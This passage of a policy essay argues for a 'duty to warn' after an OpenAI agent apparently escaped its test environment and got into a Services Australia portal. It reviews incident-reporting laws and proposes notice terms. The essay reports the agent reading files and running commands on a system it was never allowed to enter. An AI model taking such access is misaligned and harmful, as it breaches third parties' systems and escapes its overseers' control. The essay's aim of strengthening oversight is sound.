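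The direct harm appears to have been small. The agent read program files and settings and created a test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The delay could still have mattered, because the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and anyone else could have used it until Services Australia began work on the flaw in mid-September.

The Australian government was also slow. Nobody noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and Australia's own AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for nine days. A law that covered only companies would not have prevented these delays.

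### Reporting to a regulator and warning a victim

Fischer and Presta say no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breakout. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define reportable incidents narrowly, and no breakout so far has clearly qualified. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials thought even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold.

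The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. Lawyers disagree about which incidents count as serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the law might not cover future attacks.

These laws mainly require companies to inform an authority where the law applies. A report to California would not by itself have alerted Services Australia that its portal needed repair. Washington's new arrangements could have the same gap. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the White House's AI task force has put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. An ally would then depend on those officials to pass the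 news on, perhaps with a caveat restricting its use.

Australia intends to close the gap for itself. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as decided in its headline, but the government's review asked ministers only to "consider" it. The review also suggested exploring a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Legislation is due in 2027.

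### What a duty to warn would need

American intelligence agencies have had a written duty to warn since 2015, when the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 191. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans. Officials should lean towards warning in doubtful cases, but they can decline for several reasons, for example if the warning would endanger a source, including a foreign partner's source. Originator control therefore still applies in part, but an agency must justify a decision not to warn.

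An AI version would need a different trigger, because a hacked statistics portal threatens nobody's life.

| Term | The 2015 directive | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must warn | US intelligence agencies | Developers, private testers and government institutes |
| Trigger | A specific threat of killing, serious injury or kidnapping | Credible evidence that a model entered someone's system, or that a test found a specific flaw in a product in use |
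| Who hears | The intended victim or those who protect them | The affected organisation and its national cybersecurity agency |
| Deadline | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | A first notice within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Exceptions | Several, including danger to sources | Only for details that would help an attacker, with a written reason and an end date |

The reporting deadline should run from when the company has credible evidence, even if its investigation is incomplete. If OpenAI had followed a 72-hour rule from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. Developers would therefore also need a duty to check their agents' activity promptly, because the 72 hours would not start until they found evidence.

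The warning must also reach someone who will read it. Each government could name a contact on duty day and night, who would alert the national AI institute and the cybersecurity agency at the same time. The Network could keep the list of contacts and agree on what counts as an incident. Thurnherr thought such definitions were safe to share with every member, but would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies out of the Network because they could help someone steal a model. A first warning needn't contain those details. Services Australia needed to know which portal had the vulnerability and how to fix it, and could have waited to learn how OpenAI's test environment had failed.

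If the threshold for warnings were low, an agency might receive thousands of trivial notices and miss the serious one, because AI agents make huge numbers of attempts to reach websites. The duty to warn could cover successful unauthorised access, with failed attempts reported in a monthly summary. The duty also works poorly for general findings, because a model that is unusually good at hacking threatens no particular victim. Allies would need a separate promise that the host will share such findings with their cybersecurity agencies before the model is released.

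Washington has less reason to resist a narrow duty to warn than a promise of access, because a warning exposes neither the model nor the test. American officials have cited the duty to warn even for adversaries, saying they warned Iran before the bombing in Kerman in January 2024 and Russia before the attack on a concert hall near Moscow that March. An ally could fairly ask for the same treatment when an American company's AI agent has broken into one of its hospitals.
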